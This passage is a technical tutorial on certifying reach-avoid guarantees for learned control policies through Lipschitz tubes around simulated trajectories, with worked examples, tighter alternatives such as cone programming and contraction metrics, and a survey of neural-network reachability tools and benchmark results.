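The third inequality holds because the tube contains every real trajectory. The second swaps the order of the maximum and the minimum. On the first line, the arrival time can vary with the disturbance, but on the second line a single step t has to work for all disturbances. This swap is easy to overlook, and in the worked example below it loosens the bound more than anything else.

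If V̌ is positive, the replayed inputs bring the system safely into the target by a known step from every start in the ball, whatever the disturbance does. V_γ is also positive throughout the ball, so some feedback policy succeeds too, though not necessarily the learned one.

### The check as a procedure

The whole calculation fits into one loop. It carries the nominal state x, the tube radius Δ, the worst constraint margin so far and the best score so far:

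```
x ← x̄₀;  Δ ← ε_x;  worst ← +∞;  best ← −∞
for t = 0, 1, …, T:
    worst ← min( worst, γ^t (c(x) − L_c Δ) )
    best  ← max( best, min( γ^t (r(x) − L_r Δ), worst ) )
    u ← π(x);  store u
    x ← f(x, u, 0)
    Δ ← L_x Δ + L_d ε_d
return best and the stored inputs
```

Each step requires one evaluation each of the policy network, the dynamics, r and c. If the variable "worst" drops to zero or below, the loop can stop early, because no later step can give a positive score. Li and colleagues call the stored inputs "certified control inputs".

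The loop uses the constants L_x, L_d, L_r and L_c, which come from the model and the task. It doesn't need a Lipschitz constant for the policy network because it uses only the network's outputs at the nominal states. It doesn't use the learned value function V_θ or any of its constants, so errors in V_θ can't make the bound wrong. Computing the bound on V_γ doesn't require V_γ itself or its Lipschitz constant, so the bound holds even when γL_x ≥ 1 and V_γ may be discontinuous.

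Because any policy gives a valid bound, an engineer can also run the loop with several policies and keep the highest bound for each start. The README in jamesjingqili's code repository for *Lipschitz Continuous Reachability Learning* advises saving the policy every ten epochs and comparing the saved versions afterwards, since the last one is not reliably the best. Certification can use all of these versions. One may certify starts to the left of an obstacle and another may certify starts to the right, and the union of the certified balls is still sound.

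### Discounting changes the size of the bound but not its sign

V̌ is positive exactly when some step t has a positive ř_t and every č_τ up to that step is positive. As with V_γ, the discount doesn't affect these signs, so the same balls pass the test for every γ in (0, 1]. A check of whether a ball passes can therefore leave out the discount, which avoids comparing very small numbers with zero.

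This holds for a given policy, but training with a different γ generally produces a different policy, and so different nominal trajectories and a different certified set. A bound of 0.01 at γ = 0.95 may come from a large margin at a late step or a small one at an early step. The undiscounted ř_t and č_τ better indicate how close the check came to failing.

### The one-dimensional system, step by step

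Take x' = 1.01x + 0.01(u + d) again, with |u| ≤ 1 and |d| ≤ 0.5, the target below −1 and the constraint above −2. The constants are L_x = 1.01, L_d = 0.01 and L_r = L_c = 1, and ε_d is 0.5. The sum in the tube formula simplifies to

```
Δ_t = 1.01^t ε_x + 0.5 (1.01^t − 1)
```

The policy is u = −1 at every state, the strongest push towards the target. From x̄₀ = −0.5, the nominal trajectory is x̄_t = 1 − 1.5 × 1.01^t. For a ball of radius zero, that is, for this one start with disturbance, the loop produces the following numbers:

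| Step t | Nominal state | Tube radius Δ_t | Lowered r | Lowered c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.500 | 0 | −0.500 | 1.500 |
| 30 | −1.022 | 0.174 | −0.152 | 0.804 |
| 41 | −1.256 | 0.252 | 0.004 | 0.493 |
| 51 | −1.492 | 0.331 | 0.161 | 0.178 |
| 56 | −1.619 | 0.373 | 0.246 | 0.008 |
| 57 | −1.645 | 0.382 | 0.263 | −0.027 |

The nominal trajectory enters the target at step 29, but the slowest disturbed trajectory doesn't arrive until step 41, so the certificate can't be issued earlier. From step 57 on, the fastest disturbed trajectory may have passed through the target and violated the constraint at −2. A certificate issued at any step from 41 to 56 therefore proves that −0.5 is in the reach-avoid set.

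With a horizon of T = 30, the bound is negative and the check certifies nothing, even though the simulated run is already in the target. For γ = 0.99, the best score occurs at a horizon of 51, and a horizon of 100 gives the same bound because the tube is by then too wide for extra steps to improve it.

Here are the steps that work for larger balls around −0.5:

| Radius ε_x | Steps with a positive score |
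|---|---|
| 0 | 41 to 56 |
| 0.05 | 46 to 53 |
| 0.09 | 51 only |
| 0.10 | none |

The lowered r is positive when 1.01^t > 1.5/(1 − ε_x), and the lowered c is positive when 1.01^t < 3.5/(2 + ε_x). Both can hold at the same t only if ε_x < 0.1. Because t must be a whole number, the largest certifiable radius is slightly smaller, about 0.097, so the check certifies starts from about −0.597 to −0.403.

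As predicted, discounting lowers the bound. At radius zero, the bound is 0.161 without a discount, 0.096 at γ = 0.99, 0.012 at γ = 0.95 and 0.0007 at γ = 0.9. In every case, only steps 41 to 56 have a positive score.

### Is the bound tight when the policy is optimal?

Li and colleagues describe the Lipschitz certificate as potentially conservative and offer a second, slower method partly for that reason. The repository's README makes a stronger statement. There, jamesjingqili writes: "This lower bound becomes tight when the learned policy is optimal." The one-dimensional system is a good test of this, because the optimal policy is known. Constant u = −1 succeeds from every state in the reach-avoid set, and until the state is deep inside the target no other input does better. At γ = 0.99 and radius zero, the numbers are:

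| Start | Certified lower bound | True value V_γ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.096 | about 0.24 |
| −0.25 | −0.005 | about 0.18 |
| 0 | −0.10 | about 0.12 |

So the statement is false in general. At −0.5 the bound is less than half the true value, and at the other two starts it has the wrong sign. The gap comes from swapping the maximum and the minimum, not from the tube. In this system, the constant disturbances 0.5 and −0.5 drive the state exactly to the two edges of the tube, and r and c are straight lines, so the lowered values are the true worst cases.

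From x = 0, the slowest disturbance delays arrival at the target until step 111. The fastest carries the state into the target at step 52 and past −2, breaking the constraint, at step 86. Every disturbed trajectory reaches the target safely at some step, but there is no step at which all of them are in the target and none has yet broken the constraint. The certificate uses the same control sequence under every disturbance and keeps checking the fastest trajectory until the slowest one arrives, so it counts the violation at step 86. The reach-avoid definition would have stopped checking the fastest trajectory at step 52, when it reached the target.

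Other inputs can't fix this. Under any replayed sequence, the trajectories for d = 0.5 and d = −0.5 are 1.01^t − 1 apart after t steps. Both have to lie between −2 and −1, which is impossible after step 69 because the gap exceeds 1. Within 69 steps, even the strongest push can overcome the worst disturbance only from starts below about −0.255. So no input sequence can certify a start above −0.25. The true reach-avoid set extends to 0.5, so this certificate misses about 30 percent of it, however good the training is.

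The statement does hold in a special case. If there is no disturbance and the ball has radius zero, Δ_t is zero at every step and V̌ equals the score of the simulated run. With an optimal policy and a horizon long enough to include its best moment, that score is V_γ. Later in the same README, jamesjingqili lists a tight deterministic lower bound as a goal for future work, which fits the example better. Choi, Chuang and colleagues (2025) list the method as "conservative by design" in *Certified Learning of Safety Certificates*, lecture slides on this line of work.

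A negative bound is therefore even weaker evidence than a failed run, because it doesn't show that the policy fails. For example, the bound from x = 0 is negative, but the policy succeeds from there against every disturbance.

### The proof covers the replayed inputs, not the feedback policy

In the example, the policy applies the same input in every state, so replaying its recorded inputs gives the same result as running it as a feedback policy. A trained network's output depends on the state, so when a disturbance pushes the drone off the nominal path, the network usually applies a different input from the recorded one. The derivation doesn't cover the resulting trajectory, because it assumes the nominal and disturbed trajectories use the same ū_t at every step.

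An extreme policy shows that this gap is real. Suppose a policy plays u = −1 at exactly the 51 states that the nominal run visits before step 51, and u = 1 everywhere else. Its nominal trajectory from −0.5 is the same as before up to step 51, so the certified bound is still 0.096. If the policy is deployed as a feedback policy against the constant disturbance d = 0.5, the state after one step is −0.51 instead of −0.515. This isn't one of the 51 states, so the policy plays u = 1, and the state moves right and never reaches the target. A continuous network could come close to this behaviour if its output had a narrow dip at each nominal state. The certificate still correctly places −0.5 in the reach-avoid set, since the replayed inputs reach the target from there, but it proves nothing about the deployed policy.

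To cover the feedback policy, a proof has to compare f(x̄, π(x̄), 0) with f(x̃, π(x̃), d), in which the inputs differ too. If L_u is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics in the control input and L_π is that of the policy network, the gap grows by a factor of at most

```
L_x + L_u L_π
```

per step, and the tube formula holds with this number in place of L_x. The factor is valid but pessimistic. It allows for a policy that always reacts in the wrong direction, while a good policy pushes the state back towards its path. A better route is to find the Lipschitz constant of the closed loop as a whole, the function that maps x to f(x, π(x), d), because that constant includes the correction.

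The difference can decide the outcome. Consider the policy u = −x − 1.5, which pushes at full strength at −0.5 and gradually eases off. It turns the one-dimensional system into x' = x − 0.015 + 0.01d, so the closed loop has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. The separate constants give 1.01 + 0.01 × 1 = 1.02. From −0.5, with radius zero, the three possible proofs use the same nominal trajectory and give:

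| What the proof covers | Growth factor per step | Steps with a positive score |
|---|---|---|
| replayed inputs | 1.01 | 62 to 67 |
| feedback policy, constant of the closed loop | 1.00 | 51 to 74 |
| feedback policy, separate constants | 1.02 | none |

Feedback helps the system, and the closed-loop constant accounts for this, so the proof works for a wider range of arrival steps. If the separate constants are used instead, the same feedback worsens the bound and the proof fails. L_π can be far larger than 1 for a deep network, so the third row is the typical case, and a method that avoids L_π is attractive.

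The learned policy can also be used without proving anything about its closed loop. Li and colleagues can run their check at 10 Hz in their examples and suggest building it into a safety filter, a layer that overrides a controller when necessary. They point out that certifying a whole ball also removes the need for a perfect state estimate. To turn the check into a guarantee for the filtered system, the controller can check the ball around its current state estimate and, if the check succeeds, store the certified inputs and the arrival step. The first of these inputs is the policy's own choice at the estimated state, so applying it follows both the policy and the stored plan. The controller checks again at the next time step. If that check fails, it applies the next stored input, which is still valid because the real state is still in the old tube.

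The controller should also reject any new plan with a later arrival time than the stored one. Otherwise, each new plan could have a slightly later arrival time than the last, and a ferry could replan forever in front of its berth with a valid certificate at every moment. With this condition, the first certified arrival time remains a deadline for the whole trip.

### A second route through the smoothness of V_γ

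Instead of carrying a ball through the simulation, one can bound V_γ at a single point and extend the result sideways. Li and colleagues prove that V_γ has the Lipschitz constant L = max(L_r, L_c) if γL_x < 1. They use this as an argument for easier learning, but it also gives a certificate. Run the loop with ε_x = 0 and call the result b. Then

```
V_γ(x) ≥ b − L ‖x − x̄₀‖
```

and every start closer to x̄₀ than b/L is in the reach-avoid set. In the one-dimensional system L is 1, so the radius around −0.5 equals the bound itself, about 0.096 at γ = 0.99 and about 0.012 at γ = 0.95. The first route gave 0.097 for both.

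The first route never gives a worse bound than the second when both use the same run and constants. For a start at distance ε from the centre, the first route subtracts L_r (γL_x)^t ε from the discounted target term at step t. This is at most the Lε that the second route subtracts, because γL_x is below 1 and L_r is at most L. The same comparison holds for the constraint terms. At γ = 0.99, γL_x is 0.9999 and (γL_x)^51 is still 0.995, so the two routes nearly agree. At γ = 0.95, (γL_x)^51 is only 0.12, so the second route subtracts about eight times as much as the first after 51 steps.

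With the second route, which states pass depends on γ again. A small γ makes V_γ tiny at the centre but doesn't lower the constant L, so the ball shrinks. Raising γ towards 1 enlarges the ball, but the theorem no longer applies once γL_x reaches 1. The theorem also requires L_x to hold for every permitted input and disturbance, while the first route requires it only for the inputs it replays.

The advantage of the second route is that the lower bound b can come from any valid argument, such as a proof about a feedback policy. V_γ's Lipschitz constant then extends the bound from one state to a ball around it without a new simulation. For the one-dimensional system, the hand calculation showed that V_γ(0) is about 0.12 at γ = 0.99. Every start within about 0.12 of zero is therefore in the reach-avoid set, though no replayed sequence can certify these starts.

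### Where the method comes from

Simulating one trajectory and inflating it until it covers its neighbours is an established way to verify embedded systems. *Computing bounded reach sets from sampled simulation traces* by Huang and Mitra (2012) applies it to deterministic hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches. Their tool takes simulation traces from Simulink, derives error bounds from a formal model of the same system, and combines the two into a set that contains all reachable states. They tried it on a navigation benchmark, an engine controller and a satellite.

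*Verification of Annotated Models from Executions* (Duggirala, Mitra and Viswanathan, 2013) generalises the inflation step. The user supplies a discrepancy function, which bounds the distance between two trajectories in terms of the distance between their starting points and the elapsed time. For a differential equation whose right-hand side has Lipschitz constant L, one such bound is e^{Lt} times the initial distance. If we sample the trajectories at intervals of h, each step multiplies the distance by at most e^{Lh}, which takes the place of L_x in the first term of Δ_t.

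Duggirala and colleagues cover the set of starting states with balls and simulate from each centre, using a solver whose output provably encloses the exact solution. They then inflate each simulation into a tube. If the tube misses the unsafe states, the ball is safe. If part of the tube lies entirely among the unsafe states, the system is unsafe. Otherwise, they halve the radius and try again. They prove that both verdicts are correct, and that the algorithm always ends if the system is unsafe or if all its trajectories keep some minimum distance from the unsafe states.

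Neither the second verdict nor the guarantee of termination carries over to the reach-avoid certificate. Their systems have no controller that could have acted differently, so one bad tube is enough for that verdict. In a reach-avoid problem, a bad tube rules out only the inputs that produced it. Their procedure terminates because only the initial distance widens their tubes, so halving the ball's radius makes them as narrow as necessary. The radius Δ_t also includes a disturbance term, which does not shrink with the ball. In the one-dimensional system, no amount of halving certifies a start between −0.25 and 0.5.

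They also measured how many more simulations a crude growth bound requires. Their example is an electrical circuit with a resistor, a coil and a capacitor, in which all oscillations die out. The circuit's trajectories converge, but the bound based on its Lipschitz constant of 2.92 lets the distance between them grow by a factor of about 33 by time 1.2, the end of the period checked. Proving safety took 70 simulations with this bound, but only 10 with a contraction metric, a way of measuring distance under which the trajectories provably approach each other. Fan and Mitra (2015), in *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation*, later computed the discrepancy function piece by piece, so the user no longer had to supply it.

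The other half of the method, a lower bound on a policy's value, has a precedent in reinforcement learning. *Inferring bounds on the performance of a control policy* (Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues, 2009) bounds a policy's return, the sum of its rewards over a finite horizon. It uses only recorded transitions, possibly from a different policy, with no model to simulate, and shows how the tightness of the bounds depends on how densely the transitions cover the space. A follow-up for average returns, *Model-Free Monte Carlo-like Policy Evaluation* (2010), builds "broken trajectories" from single recorded steps that roughly match what the policy would have done.

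Both papers evaluate the feedback policy itself, and both assume that the policy, the dynamics and the reward are Lipschitz continuous. The policy's Lipschitz constant is the L_π in the feedback proof above. Li and colleagues don't need L_π because they can use a model to simulate the control inputs the policy produces and then hold those inputs fixed. They extend the two older lines of work by combining a target, constraints and an adversarial disturbance in a single lower bound on V_γ.

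## Why the bound is loose and how it can be tightened

In the one-dimensional example, the certificate missed about 30 percent of the reach-avoid set even with the best possible policy. The slack, which is the gap between the certified lower bound and the true value, has six sources. Here they are in the order in which the derivation introduces them:

| Source of slack | Does more computation reduce it? |
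|---|---|
| The policy is suboptimal | Often, through more training or by checking several policies |
| The simulation stops after T steps | Yes, until the tube is too wide for later steps to help |
| The replayed inputs ignore the disturbance | No, the controller has to react to the state |
| All disturbed trajectories must be in the target at the same step | Only if the method splits the tube or removes states that have arrived |
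| Round balls replace the true set of reachable states | Yes, with sets that fit better |
| Lipschitz constants replace the true minima of r and c | Yes, by computing the minima |

Smaller balls of starting states also tighten the bound, but with twelve state variables, halving the radius multiplies the number of balls to check by about 2^12, or 4,096.

The balls are only one choice of set. If X_t is any set that contains every state the system can be in at step t, then this is also a lower bound on V_γ:

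```
max over t = 0,…,T of  min{ γ^t min over X_t of r,  min over τ = 0,…,t of γ^τ (min over X_τ of c) }
```

Most of the remedies below look for smaller sets X_t.

### Reacting to the disturbance

In the one-dimensional example, the whole loss came from combining replayed inputs with a shared arrival step. Dropping either restriction recovers the missing states.

The method doesn't need a shared arrival step if it keeps replaying u = −1 but removes states from the tube once they are in the target, because their task is finished. The remaining states are at −1 or above, and a single step can take them no lower than −1.025, far from the constraint at −2. From x = 0, the last of them arrives at step 111. In one dimension the tube is an interval, so removing the finished states takes one comparison per step. In twelve dimensions, removing part of a ball leaves a set that is no longer a ball,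 and the method has to enclose it in a new set.

To drop the replayed inputs, use a controller that responds to the disturbance. Let s_t = 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.01^t, the path from 0 under the strongest push and the worst disturbance, and apply

```
u_t = −1 + 11 (s_t − x_t)
```

This controller pushes with full strength when the state is on the path, and less hard when a weaker disturbance has let the state get ahead of the path. The lead e_t = s_t − x_t then follows e_{t+1} = 0.9 e_t + 0.01 (0.5 − d_t), so it stays between 0 and 0.1. All disturbed trajectories therefore stay within 0.1 of each other, and they are all in the target at step 111. At γ = 0.99, the certified bound at x = 0 rises from −0.10 to 0.11, compared with a true value of 0.12.

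A trained policy already reacts to the state in some way. The difficulty is to prove that its reactions help.

### How separate constants lose the feedback

For a feedback policy, the growth factor L_x + L_u L_π is always at least L_x. If L_x is above 1, we can't use these separate constants to prove that any controller brings trajectories closer together.

For example, in the one-dimensional system, the policy u = −2x keeps the input within its limits for states between −0.5 and 0.5. The closed loop there is x' = 0.99x + 0.01d, so distances shrink by one percent per step. But the separate constants give a growth factor of 1.01 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.03 per step. After 100 steps, a distance has shrunk to 0.37 times its initial size, while the bound allows it to be 19 times its initial size.

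*Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations* (Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti, 2021) also uses separate constants for the dynamics. Its stability results require exponential decay, so it further assumes that some Lipschitz policy keeps ‖x_t‖ ≤ Mβ^t ‖x₀‖ with β < 1. Without disturbance, that assumption holds here with M = 1 and β = 0.99.

### What multiplying norms costs

The replayed-input tube doesn't have this problem, but it has another one when there are several state variables. Consider a double integrator, an object with a position p and a velocity v whose acceleration the controller sets. Li and colleagues model each axis of their drones this way. With a step of 0.1 seconds,

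```
p' = p + 0.1 v
v' = v + 0.1 (u + d)
```

The Lipschitz constant of one step is the norm of the matrix A = [1, 0.1; 0, 1], the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. This is 1.051. The tube formula raises it to the power t, but the true stretch over t steps is the norm of A^t:

| Steps | Power of the one-step constant | True stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
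| 100 | 148 | 10.1 |

The bound grows exponentially with time, while the true stretch grows only in proportion to time, because multiplying the norms assumes that the error points in the worst direction at every step. A single step stretches an error most when it has roughly equal parts of position and velocity. Afterwards the error points more towards position, and a pure position error doesn't grow at all.

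The loss in this example is only 6 percent at 15 steps, the horizon Li and colleagues use for the drones, but the bound is useless at 100 steps.

### The cone-programming certificate

Li and colleagues' second method keeps the replayed inputs but replaces the balls and the Lipschitz bounds on r and c with second-order cone programs. These are convex optimisation problems whose constraints can limit the length of a vector. Every local minimum of a convex problem is a global one, so a solver can find the true worst case.

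The method first encloses the dynamics between two linear functions at each step of the nominal trajectory, derived from a Lipschitz constant or a Taylor series. The set X_t then contains every x_t for which some starting state x₀ and some disturbances d₀, …, d_{t−1} satisfy

```
x_{τ+1} ≤ Â_τ x_τ + B̂_τ ū_τ + D̂_τ d_τ + ĥ_τ      for every τ < t
x_{τ+1} ≥ Ǎ_τ x_τ + B̌_τ ū_τ + Ď_τ d_τ + ȟ_τ      for every τ < t
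‖d_τ‖ ≤ ε_d,   ‖x₀ − x̄₀‖ ≤ ε_x
```

The first two inequalities apply to each state variable separately and must hold wherever the disturbed trajectories may go. One way to ensure this is to compute the Lipschitz tube first and derive linear bounds that are valid inside it. Since the program contains the whole history of the trajectory, the worst direction can't be chosen afresh at each step, as it is in the product of norms.

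Next, the method replaces the target and constraint sets with simpler subsets of them. The surrogate target is a polytope, the set where finitely many linear functions P_i x − k_i are all positive. The surrogate constraint set is the region where finitely many functions ½xᵀQ_i x + q_iᵀx + b_i are all positive, with each Q_i positive semidefinite. These functions are convex, so minimising them over X_t is a convex problem. This form suits keep-out zones because the squared distance from an obstacle is convex. A requirement to stay inside a circle gives a concave function, so one would have to approximate the circle from inside with flat faces.

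For each step t, the solver then computes

```
ř_t = min over i of  min over x in X_t of  P_i x − k_i
č_t = min over i of  min over x in X_t of  ½ xᵀQ_i x + q_iᵀx + b_i
```

These numbers replace the Lipschitz method's ř_t and č_t in the certified lower bound, and a positive result means the same as before.

In the drone race, the target has six linear conditions, such as being ahead of the other drone and within 0.3 metres of the gate's centre line. Four of the five constraints are also linear. The fifth keeps the drone out of the other's airflow by requiring a distance that grows with the height difference between them. The method first computes the largest possible height difference, then fixes the required distance and minimises the squared horizontal distance. It therefore solves 12 small programs per step, or 192 for steps 0 to 15.

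The gain is easy to calculate for the double integrator. Its dynamics are already linear, so the two linear bounds coincide and X_t is exact for the replayed inputs. A linear condition Px > k then has the closed-form minimum

```
P x̄_t − k − ε_x ‖P A^t‖ − ε_d (sum over τ = 0,…,t−1 of ‖P A^τ D‖)
```

where D is the column by which the disturbance enters. With ε_x = 0.1 and ε_d = 0.1, the nominal trajectory needs these margins to pass a condition on position or velocity:

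| Steps | Lipschitz tube, either condition | Exact, position | Exact, velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 1.13 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 43.5 | 5.95 | 1.10 |

The ball has the same radius in position and velocity, so the velocity condition has to allow for uncertainty in position. The exact position margin is still almost 6 metres after 100 steps, because the replayed inputs never correct for the disturbance.

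The Lipschitz bounds on r and c also loosen the bound. The difference between two drones' positions has a Lipschitz constant of √2, and any valid constant for r has to cover it because r is the minimum of all the target conditions. The ball method therefore subtracts √2 times the radius even from conditions that involve only one drone. The squared distance between drones loosens the bound more because its slope grows with the distance. Its constant is about 2.8 when the drones are one metre apart and 8.5 when they are three metres apart.

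Li and colleagues point out that cone programming can be less conservative than the Lipschitz method when the surrogate sets match the original ones and each X_t lies inside the Lipschitz ball. If either condition fails, the Lipschitz method may be less conservative. For example, suppose the target is a disc and the surrogate is the largest square inside it, which covers 64 percent of the area. A small ball near the rim then passes the Lipschitz check but fails the cone-programming check. Their algorithm accepts a starting ball if either method gives a positive bound, which is sound because each method is valid alone. Both methods require computation that grows polynomially with the number of state variables and the horizon.

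### Better constants and better norms

Several cheaper remedies keep the single simulation and improve only the growth bound. The simplest is to use local constants. Let L_t be the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics on the current ball of the tube, instead of on the whole state space:

```
Δ_{t+1} = L_t Δ_t + L_d ε_d
```

For a unicycle model of a car with 0.1-second steps, the Lipschitz constant is 1.105 at 2 m/s and 1.051 at 1 m/s. If the model allows speeds up to 2 m/s but the car drives at 1 m/s, the global constant bounds the growth of an initial error over 30 steps by a factor of 20. Using local constants in a narrow tube around the trajectory reduces that factor to about 4.5.

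Another remedy is to measure distance differently. A plain norm adds metres to metres per second as if they were the same thing. A weighted norm ‖αx‖, with an invertible matrix α, has the growth factor

```
L_α = ‖α A α⁻¹‖
```

For the double integrator, let α multiply velocities by 5. The factor per step falls to 1.010, which compounds to 2.7 over 100 steps. The original ball's radius can be up to 5 times larger in the weighted norm, so the bound on the total stretch is 13.6, compared with 148 under the plain norm and a true stretch of 10.1. Over 15 steps, however, changing this one weight does not improve the bound.

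One can also give each group of variables its own radius. Arcak and Maidens (2017), in *Simulation-based reachability analysis for nonlinear systems using componentwise contraction properties*, divide the state into components and bound the growth of each separately. For the double integrator, this idea takes two lines:

```
Δp' = Δp + 0.1 Δv
Δv' = Δv + 0.1 ε_d
```

At step 100, the position radius is 6.05, compared with an exact value of 5.95 and a single-ball radius of 43.5. For a system this simple, tracking two numbers instead of one removes nearly all the slack caused by multiplying norms.

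### Matrix measures and contraction

A Lipschitz bound can grow even when the trajectories converge, as in the electrical circuit described earlier. In the slides for *Locally Optimal Reach Set Over-approximation for Nonlinear Systems*, Fan (2016) gives a simpler example, ẋ = −2x, where the bound on the distance between trajectories grows like e^{2t} while the true distance shrinks like e^{−2t}.

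The matrix measure, or logarithmic norm, keeps the sign:

```
μ(J) = lim as h → 0⁺ of (‖I + hJ‖ − 1)/h
```

Under the Euclidean norm, the matrix measure of the Jacobian J, the matrix of the dynamics' partial derivatives, is half the largest eigenvalue of J + Jᵀ. If this measure is at most c throughout the relevant region, the distance between two trajectories with the same inputs after time t is at most e^{ct} times their initial distance. *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (2024) notes that such bounds hold for any c, positive or negative. Maidens and Arcak (2015), in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems Using Matrix Measures*, use them to put tubes around simulated trajectories and to bound the simulation's numerical errors.

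In the one-dimensional system with u = −2x, the continuous-time closed loop is ẋ = −x + d, whose matrix measure is −1. The initial uncertainty therefore decays to zero, and the disturbance never adds more than 0.5 to the radius. For the double integrator, the measure is 0.5, which gives a growth factor of e^{0.05} = 1.051 per step, the same as before. A matrix measure helps when the motion converges, but it doesn't correct a badly chosen norm.

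With a good norm, a converging system shows up as a contraction: μ ≤ −c for some c > 0. The theorem in *Contraction analysis of switched systems* (2011) then bounds the distance at time t by K e^{−ct} times the initial distance. The norm may also vary from place to place. A contraction metric is a positive definite matrix M(x) that satisfies

```
Jᵀ M + M J + Ṁ ≤ −2c M
```

in the sense that the right side minus the left is positive semidefinite. According to *Stability and Robustness Analysis of Nonlinear Systems via Contraction Metrics*, such a metric exists exactly when all trajectories converge to each other exponentially. For polynomial or rational dynamics, convex optimisation can search for one automatically. If the search fails, though, the system may still be contracting, because the search tests a stricter condition that is easier to compute.

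A discrepancy function, the general distance bound of Duggirala and colleagues, can combine local rates. If c_i bounds the matrix measure along the i-th segment of length h, then

```
distance after k segments ≤ e^{(c₁ + … + c_k) h} × initial distance
```

*Automatic Simulation-Driven Reachability Using Matrix Measures* (Fan, 2016) automates this kind of calculation. Later convergence of the trajectories can then offset their earlier spread.

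### Sets that change shape along the way

A fixed norm has to suit the whole trajectory. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025), in *Efficient Norm-Based Reachable Sets via Iterative Dynamic Programming*, let the weight matrix α(t) change continuously, so that the set ‖α(t)(x − x̄(t))‖ ≤ y(t) can tilt and stretch with the motion. The radius y then follows

```
ẏ = μ(α̇ α⁻¹ + α J α⁻¹) y + ‖α J_d‖ ε_d
```

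where J and J_d are the Jacobians in the state and the disturbance, and the calculation uses the worst case over the set for each term. Any smooth choice of α̇ gives a valid set. For a linear system without disturbance, choosing α̇ = −αJ makes the first term vanish, and the set is then exactly the reachable set. This eliminates the loss from multiplying norms.

With a disturbance, that shape can give a looser bound than the plain ball. For the double integrator with ε_x = ε_d = 0.1, its discrete-time version gives a position radius of 2.14 at step 30, compared with 1.13 for the ball and an exact radius of 0.75. The shape fits the initial errors perfectly but also stretches recent disturbances, which haven't had time to grow in the position direction.

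Harapanahalli and Coogan therefore treat α̇ as a control input and optimise it to make the final set small. In their two case studies, a few iterations needing little compute made the sets much tighter, and some solutions increased uncertainty early on to reduce it at the end. One can stop the optimisation at any time and still have a valid set, so the method suits an online check with a fixed time limit.

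### Carrying sets through the policy network

To certify the feedback policy itself, a method has to describe how the network's output varies with the state. An interval for each output isn't enough. For x between −0.1 and 0.1, the policy u = −2x gives u between −0.2 and 0.2. Treating the two intervals as independent gives a next state between −0.103 and 0.103, the same factor of 1.03 as before.

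CROWN, a method for bounding the outputs of neural networks, instead finds two linear functions that enclose the network on a box of states:

```
W_lo x + b_lo ≤ π(x) ≤ W_hi x + b_hi
```

In the example both slopes are −2, and substituting them into the dynamics gives 1.01 − 0.02 = 0.99, so the calculation again accounts for the feedback. The enclosure of a real network is looser, and its width adds an error at every step.

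Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019) pursued the same aim earlier with polynomials in *ReachNN*. They enclose the policy between P(x) − ε and P(x) + ε, where P is a polynomial, and use the network's Lipschitz constant to bound the error ε. They avoid intervals because intervals lose the dependence between variables.

*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes two ways to bound the system over time. One computes a new enclosing set at every step, and the other treats T copies of the closed loop as one large function and bounds that function directly. The stepwise method is faster but loses information whenever it encloses the set in a simpler shape. For example, if an upright square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide. If each later step turns and encloses the previous box, the box is 16 times as wide after eight turns,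 although the square is back where it started. Euclidean balls don't have this problem with rotation.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) combines the two options in a tool named CLIPPER. By default, CLIPPER propagates boxes one step at a time. When a check fails, it keeps linear expressions in the starting state and all disturbances, which preserve the links between variables and between time steps. It can also split the set at an intermediate step and check each piece separately, which in principle lets the pieces reach the target at different times. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) reports better performance from combining forward sets with backward sets computed from the end of the task.

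### What current tools can verify

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools on common benchmarks in continuous time. The controllers are small networks with at most five hidden layers and a thousand neurons. The table shows how many seconds each tool took to prove that the closed loop meets its specification. A dash means the report lists no result.

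| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | – | 7.1 |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 30 | 412 | 135 | – | not proved |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 30 | 2.3 | 22 | 33 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | – | not proved |
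| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | not proved | – | – | not proved |

The immrax times aren't fully comparable, because that tool assumes the network updates its output continuously instead of at fixed intervals.

The number of state variables is a poor guide to how hard a system is to verify. CORA verified the 12-variable quadrotor in 33 seconds but failed on the 4-variable docking problem, where the simulations looked stable but the computed set grew rapidly. Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear safety condition, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. JuliaReach could prove the docking property after halving the range of initial velocities. For the quadrotor, it needed starting intervals a hundred times narrower, while CROWN-Reach verified the full problem by splitting the initial set into 1,024 pieces.

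Akinwande and colleagues compare six tools on the previous year's benchmarks, converted to discrete time, the setting Li and colleagues treat. CLIPPER certified six of the eight instances whose specifications hold. It took 0.5 seconds on cruise control, while the other tools that succeeded took 10 to 111 seconds. None of the six tools proved the specification for the 12-variable quadrotor. On the unicycle, CLIPPER took 79 seconds and CORA took 13, probably because CORA's sets, unlike CLIPPER's boxes, can tilt as the vehicle turns.

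These tools mostly run offline, whereas Li and colleagues' check runs ten times a second. DiffReach, the tool in Shen and Chou's *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026), gets closer to that speed by using a graphics processor. It represents a set as a linear function of the initial uncertainty plus an error interval, and passes this form through both the dynamics and the network. Over 100 steps, it computed the sets in 0.14 seconds for a 12-variable quadrotor and 0.20 seconds for a swarm of six with 72 variables. These times don't include proving that a task succeeds. For the swarm, the sets were on average 1.37 times as wide in position as those from 100,000 sampled trajectories. Sampling misses some reachable states, so the true excess is somewhat smaller.

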